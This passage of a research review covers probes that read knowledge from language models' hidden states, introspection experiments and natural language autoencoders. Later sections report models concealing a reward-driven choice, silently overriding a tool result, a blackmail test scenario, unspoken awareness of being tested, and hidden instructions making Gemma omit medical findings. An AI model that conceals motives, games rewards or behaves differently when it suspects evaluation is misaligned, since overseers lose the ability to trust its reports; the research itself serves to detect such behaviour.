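K is the fraction of right-wrong answer pairs in which a score ranks the right answer higher. Suppose a question has two right answers, "Paris" and "the city of Paris", and three wrong ones, which makes six pairs. If the model's output probabilities order three pairs correctly, their K is 0.50. If a score computed from the hidden states orders five correctly, its K is 0.83. The difference of 0.33 is the model's hidden knowledge, a relative gap of 67%. K is an AUROC computed within a single question, so a score that depends only on how easy the question is can't get a high K.

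Gekhman and colleagues used about 1,700 questions on people's spouses, the makers of products, the record labels of musicians and the authors of books. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and had another language model mark them. They scored every answer in four ways:

- the probability that the model would produce it
- the same probability adjusted for the answer's length
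- P(True), the probability of the word "True" when the model is asked whether the answer is correct
- a linear probe on the hidden state after the model has processed the question and the answer

In one case, researchers asked Gemma which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine, and the model gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gave eight pairs. The answer's probability ranked the right answer higher in three pairs, the length-adjusted probability in two, and P(True) in five. The hidden-state probe ranked the right answer higher in all eight and put "Volvo Buses" at the top, although that answer never appeared in the 1,000 samples.

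The probe had a higher average K than any of the output scores for every model and every type of question. The relative gap averaged 40%, with 57% in Gemma, 48% in Mistral and 14% in Llama. In a smaller test on Qwen3-32B, with 200 sampled answers per question, the gap was 12.5%.

On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 of the model's answers were wrong. Gekhman and colleagues added the right answer to the list, and on 9% of all questions the probe ranked it above every wrong answer. The figure was 7.2% under a stricter test that also required the model to give the right answer a probability below 1%. Some of these successes may be luck, since the probe is more likely to rank the right answer first by chance when the model has produced only a few different wrong ones.

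These results are strong evidence that models can recognise facts they rarely state, much as a person may recognise a name on a list after failing to recall it. They are weaker evidence about the hidden states a model uses to produce its answer, because the probe uses a hidden state computed after the right answer is already in the text, while the model has to answer from hidden states computed before that.

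The advantage was also modest when the probe had to choose an answer. Always taking the most probable token gave 21.2% accuracy, averaged over the three smaller models. Choosing the most probable of the 1,000 samples raised this to 22.3%, and choosing the sample with the highest probe score raised it to 23.7%. Choosing a correct sample whenever there was one would have given 44.3%, so the probe often missed correct answers that the model had produced.

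### Causal questions and visual puzzles

Larger gaps appear when a prompt contradicts common sense. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) gave eight models questions set in fictional worlds, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer, and asked for a "Yes" or "No" that followed from the prompt. They trained a linear probe only on questions where the evidence agreed with common sense, then tested it on 80 where it didn't. The probe was at least 96.9% accurate in every model, while the models' answers were 35.0% to 52.5% accurate. The gap persisted in Qwen models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters.

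Ding and Zhang then tested whether the models used this information. They computed a direction in a late layer of Qwen2.5-7B from pairs of prompts that reversed cause and effect. On ordinary questions, removing this direction reduced the difference between the model's outputs for the two prompts by 96.3%, while removing a random direction barely changed it. But a method designed to erase everything a linear probe could decode about the answer reduced the difference by only 21.6%. Much of the direction's effect may therefore come from something other than the answer that the probe decodes.

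Changing the hidden state's component along this direction had no detectable effect on the model's wrong answers. Replacing the entire hidden state at the last token with one from a matching question that agreed with common sense corrected 57% of 42 wrong answers. However, a late hidden state largely determines the next word, so the replacement may have carried over the other question's answer. The result shows that the rest of the network can produce the right word from a suitable hidden state, but not that the original hidden state was suitable.

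The probe's success may also depend partly on how the questions are phrased. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that in their main test the answer was partly tied to the question's format, and they rely on stricter questions to show that the probe follows causal structure. On those questions, a probe for Qwen2.5-14B and the model's own answers were both 100% accurate. This result therefore supports their interpretation of the probe but doesn't show a gap in accuracy between the probe and the model's output.

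In *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, Dai, Wang and Xie (2026) studied models that process images as well as text. They showed each model a grid of cards, each describing an item's cost, weight, colour, type and compatibility with other items, and asked it to choose a set of items that met several conditions. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered every question about the individual cards correctly on 362 of 400 eight-item grids, but chose a valid set on only 5.8% of those 362. A much larger model, Gemma-3-27B, identified every fact correctly when shown one card at a time, but chose a valid set on 19.75% of the grids.

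Probes on four of the models predicted moderately well which items belonged to the right set (AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.73 on eight-item grids), but barely predicted whether the model's answer would be valid (0.52 to 0.61). Predicting individual items moderately well doesn't mean the model had found the solution, because even one wrong item makes a set invalid.

For their patching experiment, Dai and colleagues made a wrong item look attractive without changing the solution. They took 99 four-item grids that Qwen2.5-VL-3B solved before this change but not after it, and copied the hidden states at every prompt position from the successful run into the failed one:

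| Where the hidden states were replaced | Failures corrected |
|---|---|
| Block 0 | 96% |
| Block 24 | 88% |
| Block 27 | 3% |

Hidden states from an unrelated successful run corrected 0% at block 0 and 2% at block 27. The 96% is unsurprising because replacing everything after the first block is close to restoring the original picture. The drop after block 24 is more informative. The patch never directly changes the positions where the model writes its answer, so by block 27 those positions had probably already received the information they needed from the altered grid. As with the causal questions, the replacement hidden states came from a successful run, so the result doesn't show that the failed run contained the right answer.

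### How the output baseline decides the result

On the causal questions, the gap between the hidden states and the output also depended on how researchers asked for the answer. When Ding and Zhang offered Qwen2.5-7B the two causal directions as options A and B, it chose correctly 98.8% of the time, so a researcher who used this format would have found almost no gap. The model could express information that had not shown up in its "Yes" and "No" probabilities.

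In *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in 12 models with 1.2 to 14.8 billion parameters. From 50 labelled questions, they computed the difference between the average hidden states of correct and incorrect answers, and used the direction of this difference to choose answers on multiple-choice tests. They compared this method with cloze scoring, which uses the output probability of each answer's text, and lettered scoring, which presents the options with letters and uses the output probability of each letter.

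Cloze scoring can understate what a model's output contains, because one answer can have many wordings. Suppose a model is asked which gas plants absorb, and gives "CO2" a probability of 50%, "oxygen" 20% and "carbon dioxide" 15%. If the options are "carbon dioxide" and "oxygen", cloze scoring picks "oxygen", even though the two wordings of the right answer have a total probability of 65%. With lettered options, the model can put all of that 65% on the letter for "carbon dioxide".

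On three tests of knowledge, the direction beat cloze scoring in 34 of 36 comparisons, one for each model on each test. But it scored below the best lettered baseline in all 36, by 3.4 to 26.0 percentage points, and its AUROC was below the output's in every model. Using more labels, from 200 questions, still left a gap of 8.2 to 12.8 points, and a logistic-regression probe did no better than the difference of means. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that on these tests the direction mainly reflects the model's decision about which answer to give. If so, it would be right or wrong along with the model.

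This doesn't refute Gekhman and colleagues, whose questions were open-ended and mostly too hard for the models, but the gap they found between internal and output scores also depended on the baseline. P(True) was the best output score in every comparison, and without it the gap in Llama would have been considerably larger than 14%. Their definition of hidden knowledge requires the internal score to beat every score computed from the output, but they could test only a few. Also, only the probe was trained on labelled answers.

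In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) trained a classifier on the model's answer, its token probabilities, its agreement with other samples, its stated confidence and the prompt. They then measured how much adding hidden states raised the classifier's AUROC. In one task, the model had to recall the catalogue code of a security weakness or attack technique, and the classifier had to detect invented codes. Hidden states added only 0.0016 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.0040 for Llama-3.1-8B. On multiple-choice questions, they added 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama, though Llama's gain on these questions fell to 0.039 when the classifier could also use the full text of the response.

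The gains on the first task are tiny partly because there was little room for improvement. For Qwen, a classifier that used only which code the model had written already had an AUROC of 0.983. Such a classifier can learn which codes exist, so its success is weak evidence about what the model's own probabilities contain. Li and colleagues therefore measure the practical value of access to hidden states, which can be small even if the hidden states contain a lot of information about errors.

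Controlling for confidence alone also removes much of the probes' raw signal, an average of 60.3% across 14 models in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026). The methods tested couldn't recover the rest from the output. The full list of logits can retain almost everything in the last layer's normalised vector, so anyone claiming that the hidden states contain something the output lacks has to specify which layer and which summary of the output they mean.

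### Common misconceptions

The main exception to these negative results is TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed around popular misconceptions. Armstrong and colleagues found that their direction outperformed the output on these questions in 11 of 12 models, by up to 41.3 percentage points. The direction had no advantage in Qwen2.5-14B.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, found the same contrast. Besides P(True), they tested the entropy of the next-token distribution and semantic entropy, which samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning and measures how evenly they are spread over the groups. The table gives AUROCs for separating correct from incorrect answers on TruthfulQA:

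| Model | P(True) | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.94 |

On three sets of more ordinary questions and claims, P(True) scored between 0.93 and 0.95 for Qwen2-7B. A simple classifier that compared each hidden state with the averages for correct and incorrect answers did about equally well, scoring between 0.91 and 0.97. In the same comparison, P(True) scored 0.48 on TruthfulQA and the classifier scored 0.93.

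Cho and colleagues attribute the difference to misconceptions. A model may state a popular falsehood with great confidence, so a measure of confidence can't reveal the error. This explains why the output-based measure does badly, but not what the probe detects. The probe might detect whether the answer is true, or just wording that is more common in the dataset's correct answers.

Both papers have some evidence that the probes detect more than wording, but neither settles the question. Cho and colleagues found that length alone gave an AUROC of only 0.54, and that their probe also worked on paraphrases of answers it hadn't been trained on. Armstrong and colleagues recomputed their direction from the answers without the questions, and it kept 96% of its accuracy. It could therefore be tracking style, but it also worked on separate true and false statements without further training. They think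 most of the advantage comes from information about whether the answer's text is true, which larger models use when they choose an answer and smaller ones don't. The evidence for the effect of size is weak, because the advantage vanished in only one of the 12 models.

The direction that Cho and colleagues found separates true from false well in the hidden states, but it has a small effect on what the model writes. On 617 held-out TruthfulQA questions, Qwen2-7B answered wrongly 56% of the time. Adding the direction lowered this to 52%, and subtracting it raised it to 61%. Random directions changed the error rate by less than one point.

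Probes trained on TruthfulQA don't generally detect correctness on other datasets. When Cho and colleagues trained a probe only on TruthfulQA, its average AUROC on three other datasets ranged from 0.39 to 0.66, depending on the model. Training on several datasets raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 for five instruction-tuned models. The directions Armstrong and colleagues found for their three knowledge tests were similar to one another but almost perpendicular to the TruthfulQA direction. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) had also found, in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, that probes for errors generalise only between tasks that need similar skills. Probes for correctness may therefore detect the model's preferred answer on an ordinary knowledge test, and something closer to truth on questions about misconceptions.

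### Other explanations for the disagreement

Early in training, hidden states can contain information that the unembedding hasn't yet learned to use. If hidden states and answers still disagree once training is finished, the disagreement needs another explanation.

The probe and the model's answer may disagree because the probe is better calibrated. Suppose a model's margin for "Yes" is 3 when the right answer is "Yes" and 1 when it is "No". The model always answers "Yes", so it is right half the time if the two answers are equally common. A probe on the same hidden states can learn to subtract 2, which would make it right every time. Its advantage would come from a better threshold, not from information missing from the output, and the gap would disappear if we compared AUROCs instead of accuracies. In early open models such as GPT-J, probes and answers disagreed mostly when at least one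 of them was uncertain, and in those cases a small shift like this can change the result.

Calibration may help explain the results of *Revealing economic facts* (2025), in which a linear model on hidden states, trained on only a few dozen examples, often estimated economic statistics better than the language model's text did. If a language model's estimates are all too high by a similar amount, a regression can learn to correct them. But the paper also reports an advantage when the linear model had labelled examples only of other statistics, so a correction specific to one statistic can't be the whole explanation. Calibration doesn't explain the causal questions either, because most of the errors remained after Ding and Zhang used a standard method to rescale the model's "Yes" and "No" probabilities. Adding the same constant to every score also can't explain the gap in K, because it doesn't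 change how answers to one question rank.

A probe for truth may also be detecting how strongly the model recalls something. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan et al., 2026) divides false answers into two kinds. Some have no basis in what the model has learned, such as a made-up birthplace for someone it has barely encountered. Others rest on a real but misleading association, such as giving the city where someone became famous as their birthplace. The hidden states for baseless answers formed distinct clusters. Association-driven answers had hidden states that largely overlapped with those of correct answers, and standard detection methods failed on them.

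This could still produce a high overall score. If 80% of a model's errors are baseless and a probe always scores them below correct answers, but does no better than chance on the other 20%, its AUROC is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90. The probe would look like a good detector of falsehood even though it couldn't distinguish correct answers from the errors that the model makes for the same reasons it gets other answers right.

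The results on TruthfulQA are hard to reconcile with a strong version of this view, because misconceptions are familiar associations, yet probes detect them well. But Cho and colleagues used answers written for the dataset and trained their probes on matched pairs of true and false answers. A model's hidden states may contain more information about truth when it processes someone else's answer than when it produces its own mistake. Cho and colleagues leave model-written answers to future work.

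When researchers compare different questions, differences in difficulty are another possible explanation for their results. Kirin (2026) tested this in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, using a model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. A probe used the hidden states over the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, in cases where the model hadn't yet stated an answer. On logic problems, it predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the sampled tokens. On 1,164 further problems, however, those probabilities plus simple features of the question did about as well as the hidden states. Adding the hidden states raised the AUROC by about 0.05, which was not statistically significant.

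Kirin then compared right and wrong answers to the same question, to hold difficulty constant. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs, so difficulty can't account for everything it detected. But a language model fine-tuned to make the same prediction from the text of the reasoning did about as well, so much of the information was also visible in that text. Kirin could not confirm the result on school mathematics problems or on a second version of the probed model, and several attempts to use the probe to improve answers failed.

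Finally, a probe might predict a model's correctness equally well from another model's hidden states. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) gave the same questions to Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and used each model's hidden states to predict which questions it and the others would answer correctly. On the full test sets, a model's own hidden states generally predicted its success no better than another model's did. This suggests the probes mostly relied on features of the questions that any of the models could represent.

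But the models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. A perfect predictor of Llama's success would be right about Qwen's on roughly 80% of factual questions, even if it contained no information about Qwen. To remove the effect of this overlap, Ashuach and colleagues tested the same probes, without retraining them, only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own hidden states now predicted its success better in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by about 5%. This advantage appeared in the early to middle layers and grew with depth, as would be expected if it came from each model's attempt to retrieve the fact from its own memory.

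In mathematics, another model's hidden states did as well or better even on these questions, with no consistent difference at any layer. The probes may mostly detect how hard a problem is, which doesn't depend on the model trying to solve it.

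## Whether what a model says about itself matches its hidden states

Researchers can check a model's factual answers against the world, but they have to compare a statement such as "I'm fairly happy right now" with the model's hidden states. This requires a way to measure the state it describes without relying on what the model says about itself.

A model's hidden states cause everything it writes about itself, but the state that causes a statement may not be the one the statement describes. Suppose a hidden state contains a number s for how confused the model is and a number c for how friendly the conversation is, and the model rates its own confusion as 5 − 2c. The hidden state completely determines this rating, and if confusing conversations tend to be unfriendly, the rating will also be correlated with s. But changing s while holding c fixed doesn't change the rating, because the rating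 depends only on how friendly the conversation is.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic sets out four conditions for a model's report of its own state to be genuine. The report must be accurate, and it must be grounded, meaning that it would change if the state changed. A model that calls itself a transformer is accurate, but it may only be repeating its training. The state must also influence the report internally, because a model could otherwise notice an obsession by reading what it has just written. Finally, the model must represent that it is in the state. If someone stimulates a model to produce "love" just after it has written "I am thinking about", the sentence is true, but the model has only put the stimulated state into words, without recognizing that it is in that state. The swaps in the J-space that changed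 which sport a model named are open to the same doubt. Lindsey's experiments give only indirect evidence on this last condition.

Other definitions are looser or stricter. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) require a causal connection between the internal state and the report, and judge that a model's account of its own "creative" writing process doesn't qualify. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues also require the process to be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. By that standard, a model that estimates its mood by rereading the conversation isn't introspecting, since another model could read the same conversation.

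### Ratings from 0 to 9

Developers and researchers often ask models to rate their own states on a numeric scale, including in welfare assessments. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) compares such ratings with probes for four states: wellbeing (sad to happy), interest, focus and impulsivity. They take no position on whether models experience them.

They used eight open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which played the user. To build the probes, they had each model answer neutral questions under two opposite instructions, such as to be happy or sad. They then took the difference between the average hidden states under the two instructions and scaled it to give less weight to numbers that vary a lot for other reasons.

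After every reply, the researchers asked the model a question such as "Could you rate how happy you are right now, from 0 to 9?" The rating was the average of the ten digits, weighted by the model's probability for each. They then deleted the question from the conversation so it couldn't affect later turns.

The ratings and the probes drifted apart as the conversations went on. Average ratings rose for all four states, by 0.30 to 0.86 points, while the probe scores for wellbeing, interest and focus fell. Within a given turn, the connection depended on where the probe read the hidden state. The table gives the range across the four states, in standard deviations of the rating per standard deviation of the probe score:

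| Hidden state that the probe reads | Association with the rating |
|---|---|
| Average over the reply before the question | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| Start of that reply | 0.02 to 0.14 |
| Start of the next reply, after an ordinary message | −0.02 to 0.04 |
| Start of the answer to the rating question | 0.09 to 0.33 |
| Start of the answer to a question about the reply's length | 0.01 to 0.07 |

Eight models and four states gave 32 combinations to test. Before the question, the association was positive and significant in 13 of them, and in those the probe explained an average of 2.0% of the rating's variance (equivalent to a correlation of about 0.14). After the question, it was positive and significant in 19, and the probe explained an average of 13.6% (about 0.37). Both averages overstate the typical case because they exclude combinations without a positive, significant association.

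The rating question itself changed the hidden state. The probe score shifted by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with the start of an ordinary next reply. A question about the length of the previous reply caused a shift of the same size, so the mention of feelings isn't the cause. Some of the shift may come from the format, since the probe was built from ordinary replies and the model was about to write a single digit. But the question also removed most of the correlation between probe scores at the start of consecutive replies. The median correlation was 0.50 for ordinary replies and 0.12 when one of the two replies answered the rating question.

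Bad probes could also have produced a weak association, so Martorell and Bianchi tested the probes without using the ratings. When they steered a model in opposite directions along a probe, a judge model identified the intended difference between the replies, such as which was meant to be happier, in 63% to 97% of cases. When they told a model to reply in, for example, a happy or sad way and then removed the instruction, the probe scored the happy reply higher. This pattern held for all 32 combinations and was statistically significant in 31.

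Steering along the probe for a state changed the rating in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations, by an average of 0.9 to 2.1 points between the negative and positive settings. The ratings therefore depend on something in these directions. The control with random directions, which covered two Llama models, was less clear. The probe's direction moved the rating more than any of the 20 random directions did in four of these models' eight combinations.

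To be useful, a rating would also have to track the state it names. The rating was most strongly associated with its own probe, out of the four, in 9 of the 32 combinations, while picking a probe at random would give 8. In Llama 3.1 8B, the wellbeing rating had an association of 0.77 with the probe for interest and 0.10 with the probe for wellbeing. On average, the ratings were more specific to their own probes than in a shuffled control, but usually not enough for those probes to rank first. Overlap between the probes explains little of this mismatch. A model's ratings of itself were also almost as closely related to its ratings of the user as to its ratings of "the assistant" in the third person.

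Larger models did no better on the main measures. The association before the question didn't change with model size, and the ratings didn't become more specific to the state being rated, although they did become more distinct from ratings of the user. The study used one wording per state, didn't let the models reason before answering, and compressed their weights to 4 bits. Even larger models or other formats might do better. The 13.6% may partly reflect the probe detecting the rating itself, because the probe reads the hidden state at the start of the answer, from which the model computes the digit.

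### Injecting a concept and asking about it

In concept injection, the researcher puts a known state into the model and tests whether the model detects it. This avoids the need for a probe that measures a naturally occurring state.

To get a vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded the hidden state just before a model's reply to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into it, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On some trials, he added the vector to the residual stream at one layer while the model answered. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept and then named the concept correctly. A model that mentioned bread first could have inferred the injection from its own text.

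Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials with 50 random words, at the best injection strength and the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. That figure is probably slightly too high because it comes from a search for the best settings. The production models reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection, so the true false-alarm rate is probably below about 3%.

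Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did best of the nine production Claude models tested, all from 2025 or earlier. Some of the others succeeded at lower rates, but more capable models did not always do better. Models with only pretraining often reported thoughts that nobody had injected, and none had a success rate above its false-alarm rate. Versions of Claude further trained to minimise refusals sometimes had many false alarms too. Training after pretraining therefore strongly affects whether a model reports an injection.

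Random vectors produced detections only when they were about four times as strong as the standard concept vectors, and then in only 9 of 100 trials. The explanation in the prompt also mattered. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of the 50 replies suggested that the model had recognised the concept.

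Another experiment tested whether models use their earlier hidden states when the prompt doesn't mention injected thoughts. Lindsey showed a model a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and forced the answer to be an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked afterwards whether it had meant to say that word, the model usually said it was an accident. If Lindsey injected the vector for "bread" into the hidden states before the forced word, the model more often claimed that it had meant the word, and it made up a reason. Injecting the vector after the forced word had no such effect. The model's account of its intention was false, but it depended on earlier hidden states and so satisfies the grounding condition.

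### Simpler explanations for detection

An injected vector could make "yes" more likely regardless of the question. Lindsey checked this in Opus 4.1 by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. However, *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) found that a general shift towards "yes" explained Llama-3.1-8B's apparent success at detecting injected vectors.

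The same Llama model could still identify which of ten sentences contained the injection up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. A bias towards answering "yes" can't explain that. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) reports a similar result for ten token positions, using models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. All three located the injection more often than guessing would, even when the position labels were shuffled. Accuracy was low when the experiment put the concept's word into the text at that position instead of injecting the vector, so the models weren't just detecting a word that stood out.

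These models have information about where the hidden states were altered. Whether they represent it as a fact about themselves is a separate question. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever a hidden state was unusually long. The rule would detect injections reliably without monitoring anything as its own state. Ordinary trials and injection trials can't separate a model that detects interference from one that detects anything unusual, because both models would answer the same way. Singh and colleagues therefore added a third kind of trial, in which only the prompt pushes the model towards a concept:

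| Trial | If the model detects interference | If the model detects anything unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | "no" | "no" |
| Vector added to the hidden states | "yes" | "yes" |
| Prompt pushes the model towards a concept | "no" | "yes" |

Four open models often reported an injection on the third kind of trial, even when they were told to distinguish the two kinds of influence. That supports the explanation in the last column, at least for these models. Singh and colleagues couldn't run the test on Lindsey's version of Claude because Anthropic doesn't give outsiders the necessary access. They also note that passing the test would not prove that a model represents its own states, because a more elaborate rule might also pass.

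*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, December 2026) reviews a year of this research for Eleos AI and repeats existing experiments on a wide range of models. Shiller tests several explanations that don't assume introspection and concludes that they account for much of what looked like access to internal states, which generally undermines the case for introspection. Shiller calls the results messy and considers the question unsettled, because only developers can examine the models most likely to have the ability. But Shiller argues that since open models produce similar results for other reasons, it is up to the companies to show that their models are different.

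Shiller also examined how a model's idea of itself as an AI can lead it to deny having mental states. Such denials make a failure to report an injection hard to interpret, because the model might detect the injection and still write that it hadn't. *Latent Introspection* (Kulveit, 2026) found this in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. After an injection into an earlier part of the conversation, the model's sampled text denied it, but the logit lens showed clear signs of detection in the hidden states. These signs weakened in the final layers.

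Adding accurate information to the prompt about how introspection might work in AI raised the model's sensitivity to injected concepts from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only 0.6% more false alarms. The mutual information between the injected concepts and those recovered from the model rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. Perfect identification of nine equally common concepts would give log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, so the model's identification was far from complete even with the better prompt.

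### Turning hidden states into sentences

A lens produces only a list of separate words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) introduced natural language autoencoders, which produce a few paragraphs of text from one hidden state.

The method uses two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives a hidden state h in place of a token's embedding and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, processes only that description and produces a vector ĥ that should match h. Training adjusts both copies to make

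‖h − ĥ‖²

small on average. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of the same hidden state, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely. The finished versions for three Claude models explained 60–80% of the variance in the hidden states.

This objective doesn't require the description to be readable or true. The verbaliser wrote nonsense without preparation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained it to summarise the text that led up to each hidden state. They also checked whether the descriptions contained a private code shared by the two copies. Paraphrasing a description, shuffling its points or translating it into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the useful information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

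The descriptions contain many false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source the text never mentioned. Claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several token positions were more likely to be true. The researchers could measure these error rates because they could compare the claims with the text. They have no such check for claims about what a model "suspects", so they treat the descriptions as hypotheses to test by other means.

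In one case, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that instead of the tool's result. A separate method, which uses gradients to estimate how much each SAE feature contributes to an output, supported this account. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active before the tool replied, and it influenced the answer more than the tool's result did.

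Editing a description can also test whether it captures something the model uses. In another experiment, the user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the description of one token in the formula, replaced "reward" with "penalty", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the hidden state at that token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than it did without the change, and more often than when a random vector was added. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it can't have worked just by making a word from the description more likely.

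### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Safety tests are less informative if a model recognises them and behaves better as a result. Developers can check what the model writes for signs of this, but it might recognise a test without mentioning it. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, and could use this to blackmail them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give an example in which Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer and wrote nothing about a test, but a description of its hidden state included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

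To measure this across many transcripts, they sampled 50 tokens from each of the model's responses and used another model to judge whether each description referred to a test. They marked a transcript as showing awareness if at least one description did. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts showed awareness, and in seven of those 10, the model never expressed it in its own text.

For comparison, the measure marked 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The 5% threshold is therefore only slightly above the 4% background rate, although a count of two in 50 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%. Because one positive description is enough to mark a transcript as aware, the measure would mark about 5% of transcripts as aware even if the judge wrongly flagged only one description in 1,000.

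A model's actual belief about whether it is in a test isn't observable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure moved as it should when they changed the conditions:

- They compared evaluations with real use. Measured awareness was low in ordinary transcripts and higher in many evaluations.
- They steered the model with a vector computed from prompts that did or didn't state that it was being tested. In all six evaluations where they steered in both directions, measured awareness rose or fell with the steering.
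- They had Claude rewrite the user prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all 11, though several of the differences were within the noise.

The measure can also miss awareness that the model states openly. On the blackmail test, the model's text expressed suspicion more often than the descriptions did. This is partly because a sample of 50 random tokens from a response of several thousand rarely includes the relevant sentence, but even the descriptions of tokens right next to such a sentence didn't mention a test. So a transcript with no positive descriptions is weak evidence that the model suspected nothing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend the measure only for comparing conditions, since a score of 20% doesn't mean that the model thinks it is in a test a fifth of the time.

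They considered asking the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation. But a question lets the model draw new conclusions from the whole transcript, and its answer might not be honest. The results on numeric ratings are another reason for caution, because a question can change the state it is meant to measure.

### Descriptions that only reflect the prompt

A verbaliser may also draw new conclusions. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that a hidden state almost surely identifies the whole prompt, so a capable verbaliser could work out roughly what the prompt was and then write what most readers would think of it, such as that the blackmail story is contrived. The first stage of training encourages this, because it teaches the verbaliser to summarise the preceding text.

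Two of the three checks on test awareness, comparing evaluations with real use and making prompts more realistic, can't rule out that the verbaliser merely recognised the style of a test, because both change the text. Steering is better evidence because it leaves the user's prompt unchanged. But the verbaliser received hidden states that contained the added vector, so the result mainly shows that it can detect such a vector when someone adds it. The experiment with the reward formula is stronger in another way, because it connects the content of a description to the model's behaviour, but it wasn't about test awareness.

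Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their five quantitative tests, where the verbaliser had to recover known information from hidden states. A language model that could read the full text would probably do well on all five. They argue that the verbaliser has less to infer an answer from than such a model, because it receives only one hidden state and no question that hints at the answer.

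The obvious control is an input-only baseline, as with probes. Singh and colleagues used one for a different kind of report, in which a model predicts labels that researchers have computed from the model's own hidden states. In the original experiment, Ji-An and colleagues gave a model example sentences, each labeled according to how far the model's hidden state for that sentence lay along a certain direction. The model then had to label new sentences, and its success seemed to require access to its hidden states.

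Singh and colleagues trained probes on the token embeddings alone, before any layer had processed them. For directions that capture the most variation in the hidden states, these probes matched or beat the models' own predictions. In a second version, they computed the direction from randomly shuffled labels, so it no longer matched any obvious property of the sentences. The direction was still a real property of the model's hidden states, but the model's accuracy fell almost to the level it would reach by always guessing the more common label.

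They found the same problem in a task where models predicted how strongly their own hidden states favoured a remembered fact over a contradictory claim in the prompt. A probe that received only the embeddings for two names from the prompt, such as "France" and "Rome", did at least as well as the models. These controls show that success on such tasks isn't evidence of access to hidden states, but they don't show that a verbaliser's descriptions of test awareness come from the prompt alone. Showing that would require the same comparison for those descriptions.

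*What the model knows but does not say* (2026) used hidden instructions to make Gemma-3 leave serious findings out of its answers to medical questions. A judge that couldn't see the input spotted one type of hidden instruction in 49 of 50 descriptions of the model's internal state, but in only 2 of 50 answers. In one example, the answer gave general reassurance, while the description mentioned using positive language and raising no further concerns. The instruction was part of the input, so the descriptions may only reflect what the model read. They are still useful to someone who otherwise sees only the answer, but they don't show that the model had drawn a private conclusion about the patient.

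### A motive that a model learned to conceal

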